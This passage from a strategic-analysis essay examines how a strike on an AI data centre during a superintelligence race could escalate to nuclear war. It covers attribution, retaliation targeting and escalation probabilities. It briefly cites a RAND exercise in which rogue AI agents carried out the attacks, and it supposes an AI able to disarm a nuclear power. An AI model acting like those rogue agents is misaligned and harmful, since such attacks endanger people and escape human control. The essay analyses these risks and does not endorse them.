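An attack on an AI project would also be harder to end. India could stop after four days and say it had punished the terrorists, but a state trying to prevent a rival's superintelligence would have to attack again whenever the rival rebuilt. If each round carried an independent 3 percent chance of nuclear war, ten rounds would carry a 26 percent chance.

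The Russian case also differs because Ukraine's strikes, though they hurt Russia, did not threaten to conquer it or destroy all of its nuclear weapons, so Russia's leaders could limit themselves to a conventional response. Chinese leaders who expected an American AI to disarm them could not count on having that choice later. To them, the same kind of strike on an air base might seem like a step towards leaving China defenceless.

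The size of an attack also matters. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few small attacks with low casualties, and Mazarr thinks it would take nuclear weapons. Past conflicts suggest that a nuclear power would tolerate some attacks, but most of these would therefore be too small to cripple the industry, unless the project depends on only a few sites.

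### A strike on one data centre

Suppose hacking has failed to slow the American AI project, and China destroys one large data centre in the American desert, killing a dozen workers. Whether this leads to nuclear use depends on what each government believes at several points.

The risk of nuclear use depends first on what the president believes about the weapon. If China fires an intercontinental missile and the president thinks it is the first of many nuclear ones, he may order a nuclear launch before it lands. If Chinese agents instead launch drones from trucks, as Ukraine did, there is no missile warning and he has days to decide.

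The president also has to believe that Beijing ordered the attack. That would be obvious after a missile strike, but drones launched from inside the country might be harder to trace. The attackers in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were rogue AI agents, and the president might have to rule out a similar explanation here. Doubt would delay retaliation and give diplomats time to talk, but it could also lead the president to blame the wrong country.

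Even if the American president is sure that China carried out the strike, he may see it either as an attack on one AI project or as the start of a larger war. If American satellites fail the same day, or technicians find intruders in the nuclear command network, the second explanation becomes much more believable. China could reduce this danger by immediately saying what it had hit and why, but admitting responsibility would make American retaliation more likely.

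The president will probably want to retaliate. He could destroy a Chinese data centre, but China might gladly accept that exchange if it is losing the race. If he believes only a more painful response will prevent another attack, he may bomb Chinese missile bases. This could be a serious mistake, because some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. American planners might believe they were destroying conventional weapons while Chinese commanders believed they were losing their nuclear deterrent.

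China's leaders then have to decide whether the Americans will stop. If they think enough of their missiles will survive, they can respond conventionally or propose a ceasefire. If they think the next raid will destroy most of what is left, they have a reason to use their nuclear weapons first. China officially promises never to do this, though Katzke and Futerman think its recent nuclear build-up casts some doubt on the promise. Leaders who expect to lose their deterrent to American AI within a year anyway also have less to gain from waiting.

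China might begin with a single nuclear explosion over the ocean, as a very high bid in Fearon's auction. This would make sense only if its leaders believed that the explosion would frighten the United States into stopping and that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman note that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes, so the idea is not purely theoretical. A leader who doubted that nuclear war could stay limited would have a strong reason to settle before this point.

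Nuclear escalation may be easiest to prevent when the United States chooses its targets for retaliation. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the United States bombs Chinese territory, and a 30 percent chance that such a raid hits missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. If China uses nuclear weapons 20 percent of the time when the raid hits those missiles and 2 percent of the time when it does not, the overall chance of Chinese nuclear use is about 5.2 percent. If the president makes sure to spare those missiles, it falls to 1.4 percent. Sparing them would not require him to trust China or to forgo retaliation. American planners would need to know in advance which bases to avoid, and China could help by keeping its nuclear and conventional missiles apart.
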